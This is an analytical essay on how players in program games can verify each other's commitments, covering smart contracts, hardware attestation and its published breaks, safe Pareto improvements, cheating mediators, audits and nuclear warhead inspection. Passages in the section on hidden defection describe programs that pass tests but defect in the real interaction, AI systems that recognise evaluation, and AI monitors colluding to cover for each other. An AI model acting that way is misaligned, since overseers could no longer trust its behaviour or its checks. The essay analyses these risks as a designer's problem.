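*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes a contract by the moves it takes away from its owner. The paper represents the game as a tree of possible moves, and deploying a contract cuts off some of the owner's branches for the rest of the game. A contract that cuts off no branches is equivalent to having no contract.

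This method relies on the computers that run the blockchain to follow its rules. It also exposes the contract's code and data, which anyone can inspect at any time. The players could keep their programs private by depositing them sealed and having the contract act on zero-knowledge proofs about them.

Like the friend with the caps, a contract controls only what it holds, so it can't stop country 1 from launching a sneak attack.

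### Hardware that signs a report

If player 2's program has to run on player 2's own machine, the hardware can report on it. A trusted execution environment is hardware built to run code in isolation from the machine's owner. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as separating three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running. In a program game, this could work as follows:

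1. Player 1 sends a fresh random number to player 2's machine.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program and signs it together with the random number, using a key tied to the chip.
3. Player 1 checks the signature against the maker's records. It also checks that the hash matches the sealed program for which player 2 supplied a zero-knowledge proof.

The random number prevents player 2 from sending an old report. The program can also create its own signing key inside the hardware and include it in the report. If player 1 accepts only messages signed with that key, it knows that the checked program wrote them, even though it has never read the program.

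The component that both players accept without checking is now the chip. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that this means trusting the maker's supply chain, its firmware (the software built into the chip) and its system for distributing keys. Researchers published several weaknesses in 2025 and 2026, each of which removed a guarantee that the steps above need:

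- **TEE.fail (October 2025)** removed the guarantee that a report is genuine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers forged a report with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the weakness also affects AMD's latest protections and the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.
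- **StackWarp (January 2026)** removed the guarantee that a protected program on an AMD processor runs as written, as SecurityWeek reported.
- **Fabricked (April 2026)** removed both the secrecy of protected memory on AMD servers and the guarantee that their reports are genuine, according to Tom's Hardware.
- ***Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026)** showed that, on one generation of AMD processors, a valid report no longer proves that the firmware is up to date.
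- **Mior and Skyfall (November 2026)** both removed the secrecy of protected data on AMD servers. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) adds that Mior also allows a server's operator to alter a protected program's memory and fake the signed report.

The chip makers' responses depended on whether an attack requires physical access to the machine. TEE.fail does, and Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) its position that the product is not meant to resist such attacks. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD did issue fixes for StackWarp, which it rated low severity, and for Mior and Skyfall.

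Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who rents a server from a large company, because that company has guards and a reputation to protect. In a program game, the machine may belong to the opponent, who can open the case in private and gains by doing so. Two players who rely on attestation should therefore keep the hardware in a building that neither controls.

They could also limit attestation to deals worth less than an attack would cost. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* argues similarly that the known weaknesses shouldn't prevent the use of such hardware against academic fraud, since forging a report takes cutting-edge expertise. That may deter someone who wants to fake a result in a paper. But Schneier on Security describes TEE.fail as a cheap and simple attack, so the limit on a deal's value would be far too low for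 a deal between states.

### An agent that both sides build

The players could design a new agent together, watch it being built on neutral ground, and give it control of whatever they are bargaining over. They would not need to inspect each other's programs, which could stay secret because the new agent needs to contain only the agreed compromise. Companies and international organisations already work somewhat like this, in that their founders write the rules together, supply the resources and monitor the result. For AI agents, the idea seems to exist only as an informal proposal without a detailed protocol.

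Suppose player 2 has to build the machine and player 1 suspects that it will be rigged. Player 2 could build $n$ copies, from which player 1 picks all but one at random to take apart. If exactly one copy is rigged, it survives with probability $1/n$. Player 2 then gets 4 if the rigged copy survives and 1 if player 1 finds it, for an expected payoff of

$$\frac4n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=1+\frac3n.$$

With only two copies this is 2.5, already less than the 3 player 2 would get by building them honestly. But the method works only if taking a machine apart reveals that it is rigged. If player 2 supplies the compiler or the chips, they could use Thompson's trick to put the same invisible flaw in every copy.

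The original players also still exist and can act on their own. Player 2 might contribute half its army to the joint agent and keep the other half. Supporters of the idea reply that a joint agent would outcompete any player that stayed outside it. That is plausible once the joint agent controls most of the resources. Until then, each player would like the other to hand over its own first, so they would need an escrow or a simultaneous transfer.

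### Checking the move afterwards

If player 1 can see player 2's move, it doesn't need to know which program produced it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are verifiable ex post, meaning that the other players or an outside observer can tell from watching the game whether someone broke them. Courts or the loss of a good reputation can then penalize whoever did. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this kind of verifiability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement, which makes sense because a court has to establish a breach before it can punish one.

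If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to cooperate, a player who defects gains 1. If others notice a defection with probability $d$ and the penalty is $P$, the promise holds when $dP\ge1$. The deposit of 2 in Hubáček and Yeo's contract is therefore large enough if the victim notices at least half of all defections.

This promise is easy to agree on because both players expect to get 1 each without it. In many other games, the players disagree about what would happen without a deal. If each expects to win, no single outcome looks like an improvement to both. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement to get around this problem. It is a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off and can leave someone better off, however the players would have played the original.

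Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's own territory, and most of it is in dispute. Each country claims either the full seaway or only the disputed part, and backs its claim with its navy or just an announcement. A country that claims the full seaway while the other claims only the disputed part faces international outrage and gets −10. Announcing a partial claim is strictly better than making a full claim of either kind, whatever the other country does, so both countries will make partial claims. (The paper compares the two naval claims instead and says that the partial one is strictly better, but in its payoff table they tie in one case. The conclusion is the same.)

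The remaining game is about whether to send the navy. If only one country does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If each expects to be the one that gets 5, they can't agree on a fixed outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total.

They can still agree to play a token game. Each country seals the word "navy" or "announce" in a cryptographic commitment, and then both open them. The two words determine a lottery, and the countries carry out whatever it selects:

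| Words | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both "announce"** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% both announce partial claims, 40% country 1 takes the full seaway, 40% country 2 does |
| **Only country 1 "navy"** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Country 1 takes the full seaway with probability 2/3, otherwise country 2 does |
| **Only country 2 "navy"** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same with the countries reversed |
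| **Both "navy"** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% both announce partial claims, 50% both send their navies |

"Takes the full seaway" means that one country claims it all with its navy while the other claims it all by announcement. The first country gets 8 and the second gets −1. Neither would risk a full claim without a binding agreement, but the total of 7 is higher than the total of 5 in the original game when only one country uses its navy.

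Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last row, but the formula and the lottery shown here both give the correct value, −4.) Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which choices are better, so the countries have the same reasons to choose each word as they had to choose the matching action. If they play both games the same way, a country that sends its navy alone still gets 5, and every other payoff rises.

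An observer can verify the result using only the opened words, a random draw that neither country could control, and the moves. Nobody has to see how either country made its decision. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier approach, players instructed representatives to pursue altered goals, so others had to be able to tell what goals a representative really had.

The argument assumes that players never choose strictly dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is questionable for people, since a government that wouldn't risk −10 might well risk −4. If both governments became bolder for that reason, the token game could leave them worse off.

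Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare three types of promise that players can verify afterwards:

| Promise | How hard it is to find a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| **Not to take certain actions** | NP-complete, so probably infeasible in the worst case for large games |
| **To follow a token game with lotteries** | Feasible, in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the game |
| **To act on what each player would have done anyway** | Feasible if all players reveal this, but NP-hard if only one does |

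In the last case, an improvement exists whenever the original game could end in an outcome worse than some alternative for one player and no better for the others. But the players must credibly show what they would have done, for example by planning to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. A player whose plan exists only in its program would have to prove that it would have run that program.

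### Adding money and outsiders

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players attach payments to token games. Their example is a game of Chicken in which both players get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, the player who swerves gets 1, and the player who dares gets 6 if it is player 1 or 5 if it is player 2. A token game with payments can turn player 1's payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 6 into −6, 2, 3.6 and 6 while leaving player 2's unchanged. Token games without payments can't improve on this game, because it has no dominated actions like the full claims. Letting players promise to destroy some of their own payoff also makes new improvements possible, but in two-player games these benefit only one player.

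Players can even sell securities on their own bad outcomes. In a symmetric version of Chicken, a lone darer gets 5, and every outcome totals 6 except both daring, which totals −18. Before playing, the players sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both choose "dare" in the token game. If both do, they actually choose an outcome that totals 6 instead of crashing, pay the outsider 24, and end up with −9 each, as in the original game. In the usual mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. The players split that price equally and keep it whatever happens, which raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

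The buyer profits if the players crash by both choosing "dare", so the scheme requires that the buyer can't influence them. The players also must not make any other binding commitments before the sale, since they could use these to raise the price by making a crash more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods, except for outside buyers, on random two-player games with 3 to 9 actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments did especially well, producing safe improvements more often and with larger gains than earlier methods. But random payoffs may not resemble the disputes that people care about. Players still have to agree on which improvement to use, and the experiments suggest that allowing payments makes this bargaining harder.

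The weakness of checking afterwards is that the harm has already happened. A penalty can deter a defector who will still be there to face it, but it is little use against an attack that destroys the victim or the court. The penalty also depends on someone noticing the breach, and the next section covers defection that an honest check misses.

### Committing first

All of these methods let players bind themselves, and a player can use that ability to threaten others. A threat that would also hurt the player making it is normally not credible, but a smart contract can remove the option of backing down. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, player 1 deploys a contract that ruins both players unless player 2 chooses an outcome in which player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1. Player 2's best choice is then to accept the loss.

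The same is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose player 1 publishes this binding rule before player 2 has submitted anything:

> If the other program always cooperates, cooperate with probability 0.4; otherwise defect.

Player 2 expects 1.2 if it always cooperates and at most 1 if it does anything else. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 expects 3.6, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Player 2 can't avoid this choice by deploying a contract of its own, because player 1's rule already determines player 1's response. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty one.

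Allowing only contracts that can't react to each other would prevent this threat. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such contracts could only fix an action or the probability of taking it, so the restriction would also rule out CliqueBot and every other conditional program.

Simultaneous submission is a better solution. If neither player sees the other's program before submitting its own, player 1 can't use its rule to pressure player 2 into a particular program. Suppose player 2 submits FairBot. FairBot finds no proof that player 1's program will cooperate, so it defects. Player 1's program also defects, and both players get 1. Player 1 would have gotten 3 by submitting FairBot too. The players can enforce simultaneity by sealing their programs and opening them only after both seals have arrived, and they can count a refusal to open as defection.

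This works only if player 2's program doesn't give in to threats. A program with a threshold can read the threat when the programs run and give in, even though its owner never saw the threat. The deadline also has to cover every way a player can bind itself. Anyone can deploy a contract on an open blockchain at any time, so player 1 could deploy one in advance that destroys player 1's savings unless player 1 submits the extortionate program, and then make sure player 2 hears about it.

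### How the methods compare

| Method | A player shows a false program | A player replaces the program later | A player acts outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escrow or smart contract makes the move** | Prevented, because the submitted program is the one that runs | Prevented, if the rules allow no changes or withdrawals | Not prevented, since it controls only what it holds |
| **Hardware attests to the code** | Detected, if the chip and its keys are secure | Detected, if each message carries a signature tied to the checked program | Not detected |
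| **Both sides build an agent** | Prevented, if both can check the design, tools and parts | Prevented, if neither side can alter the agent afterwards | Prevented only if the players have handed over the means to act |
| **Others check the move afterwards** | Doesn't matter, because only the move counts | Doesn't matter, for the same reason | Punished, if someone sees it and the penalty is large enough |

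## What happens when a party suspects defection behind a good verdict?

In August 2023, the hacker George Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Hotz disagreed, and the next day he argued in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) that each player wants to convince the other to cooperate and then to defect itself.

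LessWrong commenters continued the argument under *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*. One commenter on Hotz's side wrote that sharing source code exposes weaknesses and that each AI has an incentive to send a false copy. Another replied that nobody has to receive any code, because negotiators can examine each other inside an arena that reveals only its verdict. Hotz's defender answered that an AI could send a negotiator that has no information about the AI's real goals, get the best terms it can, and then defect.

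The arena's defender treated this as a separate problem, which is fair because open source code has it too. The defender also argued that lying about whether one will respect a verdict wastes resources on conflict, so the parties have an incentive to coordinate to avoid it. This argument is less convincing, because mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also wasteful, and each player still does better by defecting.

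### Where defection can hide

A player who sees "deal" and still feels uneasy could suspect any of these:

- **The examined program.** It contains behaviour that the examiner missed, such as a branch that defects in one rare case.
- **A different program.** The examined program is harmless, but something else makes the move, which attestation tries to rule out.
- **The mediator.** It reported "deal" without examining anything, or for a bribe.

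How much the suspicion matters depends on who makes the moves. Let $s$ be the probability that player 2 will defect if it can. Player 1's expected payoffs after "deal" are:

| After "deal" | If player 1 cooperates | If player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The arena makes both moves** | 3 | Not possible |
| **Only player 1 has bound itself** | $3-3s$ | Not possible |
| **Both players move freely** | $3-3s$ | $4-3s$ |

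When the arena makes both moves, player 1 gets 3 whatever the value of $s$, even if it believes the worst about player 2's intentions. When both players move freely, defecting is better by 1 for every value of $s$, so player 1 would defect even if it trusted player 2 completely. Suspicion changes player 1's decision only when accepting the deal binds it to cooperate and player 2 may still be able to defect.

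Suspicion is harmless only if the arena carries out the agreed actions directly. If it instead runs each program and carries out whatever action the program outputs, a program can still defect through a branch that the examiner missed.

### When every change can go unseen

Duclaux and colleagues prove a result for the case where examining a program reveals nothing that matters. In their model, a program receives a signal about its opponent instead of reading it. The signal assigns a probability to each program that the opponent might be. Let $\tau_2(p)$ be the signal that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits $p$.

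Player 1 has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing that signal. More exactly, for every program $p$ it might submit, every signal $m$ its own program might receive, and every action $x$, there is a program $p'$ with

$$\tau_2(p')=\tau_2(p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p'(m)=x.$$

The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

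1. Suppose two programs cooperate with each other in equilibrium, and player 1's program receives the signal $m$.
2. By the definition, some other program looks the same to player 2 and defects when it receives $m$.
3. If player 1 submits that program, player 2's program receives the same signal as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 4 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

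Mutual defection survives, as it does in any program game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose own deviations are all detectable still loses the benefits of cooperation if the other player's program is too obscure. If only player 2 has undetectable deviations, then by the same argument player 2 defects in every pure equilibrium. Player 1 would then get 0 by cooperating and could secure at least 1 by submitting "always defect", so it defects too.

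In Duclaux and colleagues' example of black-box testing, player 1 sees only how player 2's program behaves on a set of test inputs, so player 2 can make the program behave differently on any other input without being caught. Testing deters defection only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction, as with ε-grounded FairBot's simulations. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

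The theorem covers only two players with a finite set of programs, and it requires that every possible change can go unseen. It doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random. Player 1's program might then receive any of several signals, and the definition guarantees only a disguised program that defects on one of them, not on all of them at once. The theorem also leaves open whether cooperation survives when an examiner catches some deviations and misses others.

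### How much does a player need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on those intermediate cases using the eight programs from their population study. Identifying one program out of eight takes three bits of information. They define transparency as the fraction of those three bits that a signal supplies on average, so 0 means the signal is useless and 1 means it identifies the opponent.

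Each program then follows a threshold rule. It cooperates if, given its signal, there is at least a probability α that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. Duclaux and colleagues call α the program's caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 therefore accepts up to a 20% chance of facing an opponent it would rather defect against. Even DupocBot, which no opponent can exploit when it reads the opponent's code, becomes exploitable under this rule.

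They used two kinds of signal. A behavioural signal makes it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against the other programs, and a syntactic signal makes it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. These are the lowest levels of transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
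| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and a behavioural signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 results in mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycle endlessly and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

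So cooperation doesn't require complete openness, unless players insist on certainty. But the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to other settings, because they depend on these eight programs, this rule, and an assumption about pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative signal can ever destroy an equilibrium that a less informative one sustains.

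Some proposals for AI safety have AI systems check one another. In that setting, mutual cooperation means covering up for each other, so a designer who wants to prevent it would keep the systems' knowledge of each other below the threshold needed for cooperation.

### When one number is enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a very small signal can sustain cooperation. Each program receives a single number that measures how differently the two programs make the present decision. A mediator could supply this number, or it could come from something the players can see, such as a shared code base.

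One of their examples uses the payoffs used here. Each player submits a threshold θ, and its program cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most θ. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program and uniform between 0 and 1:

$$d_i=|\theta_1-\theta_2|+Z_i.$$

If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. Now let player 1 lower its threshold to $1-x$, with $x$ at most ½, in order to defect more often. It then defects with probability $2x$. But the gap has grown to $x$, so player 2's program defects with probability $x$. Player 1 expects

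$$2x+3(1-x)=3-x,$$

which is less than the 3 it had. With $x=0.2$, for example, it defects 40% of the time, player 2 defects 20% of the time, and player 1's payoff falls to 2.8. Lowering the threshold further, or raising it above 1, is also worse than leaving it alone. So two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium, even though neither program sees anything of the other except one noisy number.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, some measure of difference that takes only the values 0 and 1 sustains that outcome in equilibrium. Their construction is CliqueBot with an outside party comparing the programs. The signal is 0 if both players have submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its agreed part if the signal is 0 and punishes if it is 1.

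A verdict of "deal" or "no deal" is also a signal with two values, so this result supports the arena's defender on one point, that showing players so little doesn't in itself rule out cooperation. It also agrees with the theorem on undetectable deviations. Oesterheld and colleagues find that if the number is always the same, only the base game's equilibria remain. Cooperation depends on whether the signal changes when a player's behaviour changes, and one well-chosen bit can reveal such a change better than a full printout of an unreadable program.

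Another advantage of natural measures of similarity is that they can favor equal payoffs, whereas the folk theorem for ordinary program games allows very uneven deals. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games like this one, under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. This is roughly because a player who was getting less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's program.

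Learning to cooperate this way is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation is worth −1 to each player and full defection −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended in mutual defection in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and doing as well as possible against random opponents. They cooperated almost fully after this practice, but less once they trained against each other. Of these 28 pairs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

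### Deciding whether to trust a pass

Most real examinations catch some defectors and miss others. Suppose that accepting a deal binds player 1 to cooperate, and that refusing gives it 1. Betrayal now does lasting damage, so that a betrayed player 1 gets −20 instead of 0. If $r$ is the risk of betrayal, player 1 should accept when

$$3(1-r)-20r\ \ge\ 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{2}{23}\approx8.7\%.$$

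Let 20% of potential partners be hidden defectors. Without an examination, player 1 refuses everybody, because 20% is far above its limit. (With the usual payoff of 0 for a lone cooperator, the limit would be 67%, and it would accept without checking.)

Now suppose an examiner passes every honest program and misses 25% of defectors. By Bayes' rule, the risk that remains after a pass is

$$r=\frac{0.2\times0.25}{0.2\times0.25+0.8}=\frac{0.05}{0.85}\approx5.9\%.$$

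After a pass, player 1 accepts and expects about 1.65 from the deal. Averaged over passes and failures, the examination raises its payoff from 1 to 1.55. A perfect examination would raise it to 2.6, so player 1 loses most of the possible gain because some defectors pass. If the miss rate rises above about 38%, the remaining risk after a pass exceeds 8.7% and player 1 refuses everyone again. The examination then has no value to player 1, even if it still catches more than half of the defectors.

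This calculation assumes a fixed miss rate, as if defectors submitted the first program they wrote. A defector who can run the examination in private will try several. If the examiner misses each version independently with probability 25%, at least one of two versions passes with probability $1-0.75^2\approx44\%$, which is already too high for player 1. With ten versions, the probability is 94%, and the risk of defection after a pass is about 19%, almost as high as without an examination.

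The miss rate also affects how many players will want to defect. Let $m$ be a defector's best chance of passing. If player 1 accepts everyone who passes, an honest player 2 gets 3, while a defector gets 4 if it passes and 1 if it doesn't, or $1+3m$ on average. A player who cares only about these payoffs will be honest if $m$ is below 2/3. Above 2/3, such a player always defects, so player 1 accepts nobody. Undetectable deviations are the extreme case, with $m=1$.

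An examination can therefore deter greedy players and still be too weak for player 1 to rely on. With $m$ at 50%, no player can raise their payoff by defecting. But if 20% of players would defect anyway to do damage, player 1 refuses every deal, and the honest players lose 2 each.

The examiner can make private rehearsal less useful by choosing its tests at random after the players have sealed their programs. A program that misbehaves on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time. But if the program can recognise the real game and defects only then, no number of tests on other inputs will reveal the defection.

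### A mediator that cheats

The examiner may also have something to gain. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can therefore lie to each one about the others. They call a deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees still has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation would benefit the auctioneer more than following the rules.

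In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer should charge $60 but can charge $99, because the winner can't rule out that someone else bid $99. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't overcharge this way. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high the bidder would go, so inventing a rival bid of $70 risks losing the sale.

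Among the auctions that earn the seller the most, and in which only the winner pays, Akbarpour and Li find that none has all three of these properties:

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Bidders do best to be honest | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) adds that even a sealed first-price auction can fail if the auctioneer has private information of its own. After hearing the other bids, the auctioneer may profit by quoting the last bidder a slightly lower minimum price.

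An arena that receives both sides' limits is in the same position as the second-price auctioneer. Suppose a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 60. A dishonest arena could report an agreed price of 41 to the seller and 59 to the buyer, then keep the difference of 18. Neither party would see anything suspicious. Akbarpour and Li give a similar example of a middleman who quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller set. The players can prevent this by having the arena publicly announce one price to both.

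A false "no deal" is harder to prevent, because it could always be the honest result of the other player's program failing. If a rival company bribed the arena, the arena could stop two honest players from cooperating and reduce each one's payoff by 2 without either ever knowing.

A player learns that a "deal" verdict was false if the other player then defects. But if everyone knows that the examiner misses 25% of defectors, a dishonest arena can blame an honest mistake, so only a pattern of betrayals would expose it. In the example above, an honest arena would have about 6 betrayals in every 100 deals, and less than one chance in 1,000 of having 15 or more. Players could notice such a pattern only if they pooled their records, which those who value secrecy may not want to do.

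Mediators on blockchains already face these temptations. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) examines auctions in which traders bid to have a builder include their transactions in the next block. The builder sees the winning transaction, so it can replace that transaction with its own copy instead of collecting the bid. The paper lists three kinds of safeguard: showing the builder less when it decides, making transactions more costly to copy, and making defection visible and punishable.

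*Credible Auctions* notes that the problem disappears if everyone bids simultaneously and in public, but then no bid stays private. Cryptographic commitments offer a compromise. In *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025), bidders seal their bids and put down collateral, and a smart contract destroys the collateral behind any bid that nobody opens. An auctioneer could plant fake bids and open only the useful ones, but it would lose the collateral on the rest. Once the bids are open, the contract determines the winner and the price without input from the auctioneer. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), Chitra and colleagues have shown that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain. These auctions keep bids secret only until they are opened, but a player in a program game may need its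 program to stay secret afterwards.

### Audits and disputes

Players could keep their programs sealed in most cases and open a few at random to an auditor. Suppose an auditor catches 75% of hidden defections, and the penalty is 10. Defection gains a player 1, so auditing a fraction $a$ of deals deters it if

$$a\times0.75\times10\ge1,$$

which requires an audit of about 13% of deals. The players and the arena must not be able to influence which deals the auditor picks, so the choice should come from a joint random draw.

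Audits also hurt honest players when they leak private information, and lighter penalties require more frequent audits. In the first section's example, a threatener who learned a player's threshold could extort 10. If every audit led to such a leak, a 13% audit rate would reduce an honest player's expected payoff per deal from 3 to about 1.7, still more than the 1 it gets without a deal. With a penalty of only 4, the audit rate would have to be 33%, and the expected loss of 3.3 would leave an honest player better off without the deal.

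If the players use secure computation instead of an arena, the protocol can sometimes identify a cheater. Each player signs its messages and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the steps, so an invalid proof is evidence that anyone can check. Blame for a missing message is harder to assign. If player 1 claims that a message never arrived and player 2 claims to have sent it, an outsider can't tell who is lying unless the messages pass through a public board. This kind of evidence can identify only a player who broke the protocol, not one who followed every step and then acted against the verdict.

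A third option is to open the records only after a betrayal. This works if the players sealed their programs with cryptographic commitments before the examination and the arena recorded the random numbers it used. A judge can then run everything again and find out where the defection was hiding:

| What the judge finds | Where the defection was |
|---|---|
| **The sealed program defects, and the repeated examination still returns "deal"** | In behaviour that the examiner missed |
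| **The sealed program cooperates, but player 2 defected** | In another program, or in player 2 acting by hand |
| **The repeated examination returns "no deal"** | In the mediator, or in a fault in its machine |

Suppose an auditor repeats the examination and gets a different result from the arena. The auditor and the arena can each seal a record of every step, and the judge can question them to find where the records first differ. Each question halves the range of steps left to search, so 20 questions are enough for a million steps. The judge may then need to check only the step where they first differ, without seeing the rest of either program.

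A right to demand disclosure gives players a new way to steal secrets. If an accusation is enough to open player 2's program, player 1 can invent a betrayal to see inside it. The accuser should therefore have to show some evidence first and lose a deposit if the accusation is false. A player whose secret is worth more than the deposit is still exposed.

### What a "no" reveals, and to whom

Repeated verdicts leak information even if every verdict is honest and short. In a trade, a "deal" commits the parties, but they usually lose nothing from a "no deal", so a patient player can learn from refusals. Suppose a buyer's limit is 60 and the seller's is 40. In a single negotiation, they might trade at 50. But if the seller can return as often as it likes, its negotiators can demand 100, then 90, 80, 70 and 60. The fifth verdict is "deal" at 60, which leaves the buyer with no gain.

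The arena could limit the number of attempts, charge for each one, or make a "no" final for a fixed period. It could also give some wrong answers on purpose. Finding a threshold between 0 and 200 takes eight reliable answers to yes-or-no questions. If each answer has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, it takes about 40 on average, because each answer provides only about 0.19 bits of information.

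Such errors also make the verdict less useful to honest players. If the arena rejects 25% of honest programs as well as passing 25% of defectors, the risk of defection after a pass in the earlier example rises from 5.9% to 7.7%. That is still below player 1's limit of 8.7%, but a quarter of honest partners lose their deal.

A refusal also doesn't show who is to blame. Suppose the examiner misses 25% of defectors and fails 10% of honest programs, and the arena reports "no deal" if either program fails. An honest player 1 who sees "no deal" knows that its own program may have failed. Its estimate that player 2 is a defector rises from 20% to about 50%. If it retaliated after every refusal, it would attack an honest partner about half the time. An outside court couldn't tell which player to suspect, because both receive the same verdict.

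An explanation would help but would give away more. Announcing that player 2's program failed would cast suspicion on player 2, and adding that the program gives in to threats above 50 would reveal the secret the arena was supposed to protect. The arena could instead tell each owner privately why its own program failed. Honest owners could then correct their mistakes, but a defector would learn which part of its program to disguise before the next attempt.

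## How has nuclear warhead inspection dealt with the same problem?

A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors could rule this out by measuring each object closely, but the same measurements would reveal how the warhead works. According to MIT News, the search for a workable method began in 1963.

Treaties have avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, but it didn't monitor the thousands of warheads in storage. A treaty covering those would need a test for individual warheads. The country that owns the warhead, the host, would have to convince an inspector that the object is genuine without revealing its design.

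### Information barriers

The earliest answer, the information barrier, resembles the sealed arena. It is a device that takes secret measurements of an object, compares them with agreed criteria, and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

The host and the inspector both have reason to distrust an information barrier, the device that measures a warhead and shows a green light if it passes. The host fears that the device stores or transmits what it measures, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns on the green light for any object. Reassuring one side makes it harder to reassure the other. The host can be confident that nothing leaks if it supplies the device itself, but the inspector can't take the device apart after it has measured a warhead, because it may still contain secrets. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead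 Verification*, report that people who work on information barriers usually conclude that the host would supply them. They consider it extremely difficult for an inspector to check such a device in a building that the host controls.

Two international projects developed barriers. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a test of agreed attributes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the test confirmed only that the object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different weights) was within agreed limits. A host that knows the limits can use them to cheat. For example, if the minimum were 2 kg and a real warhead contained 4 kg, the host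 could remove half the plutonium and still pass.

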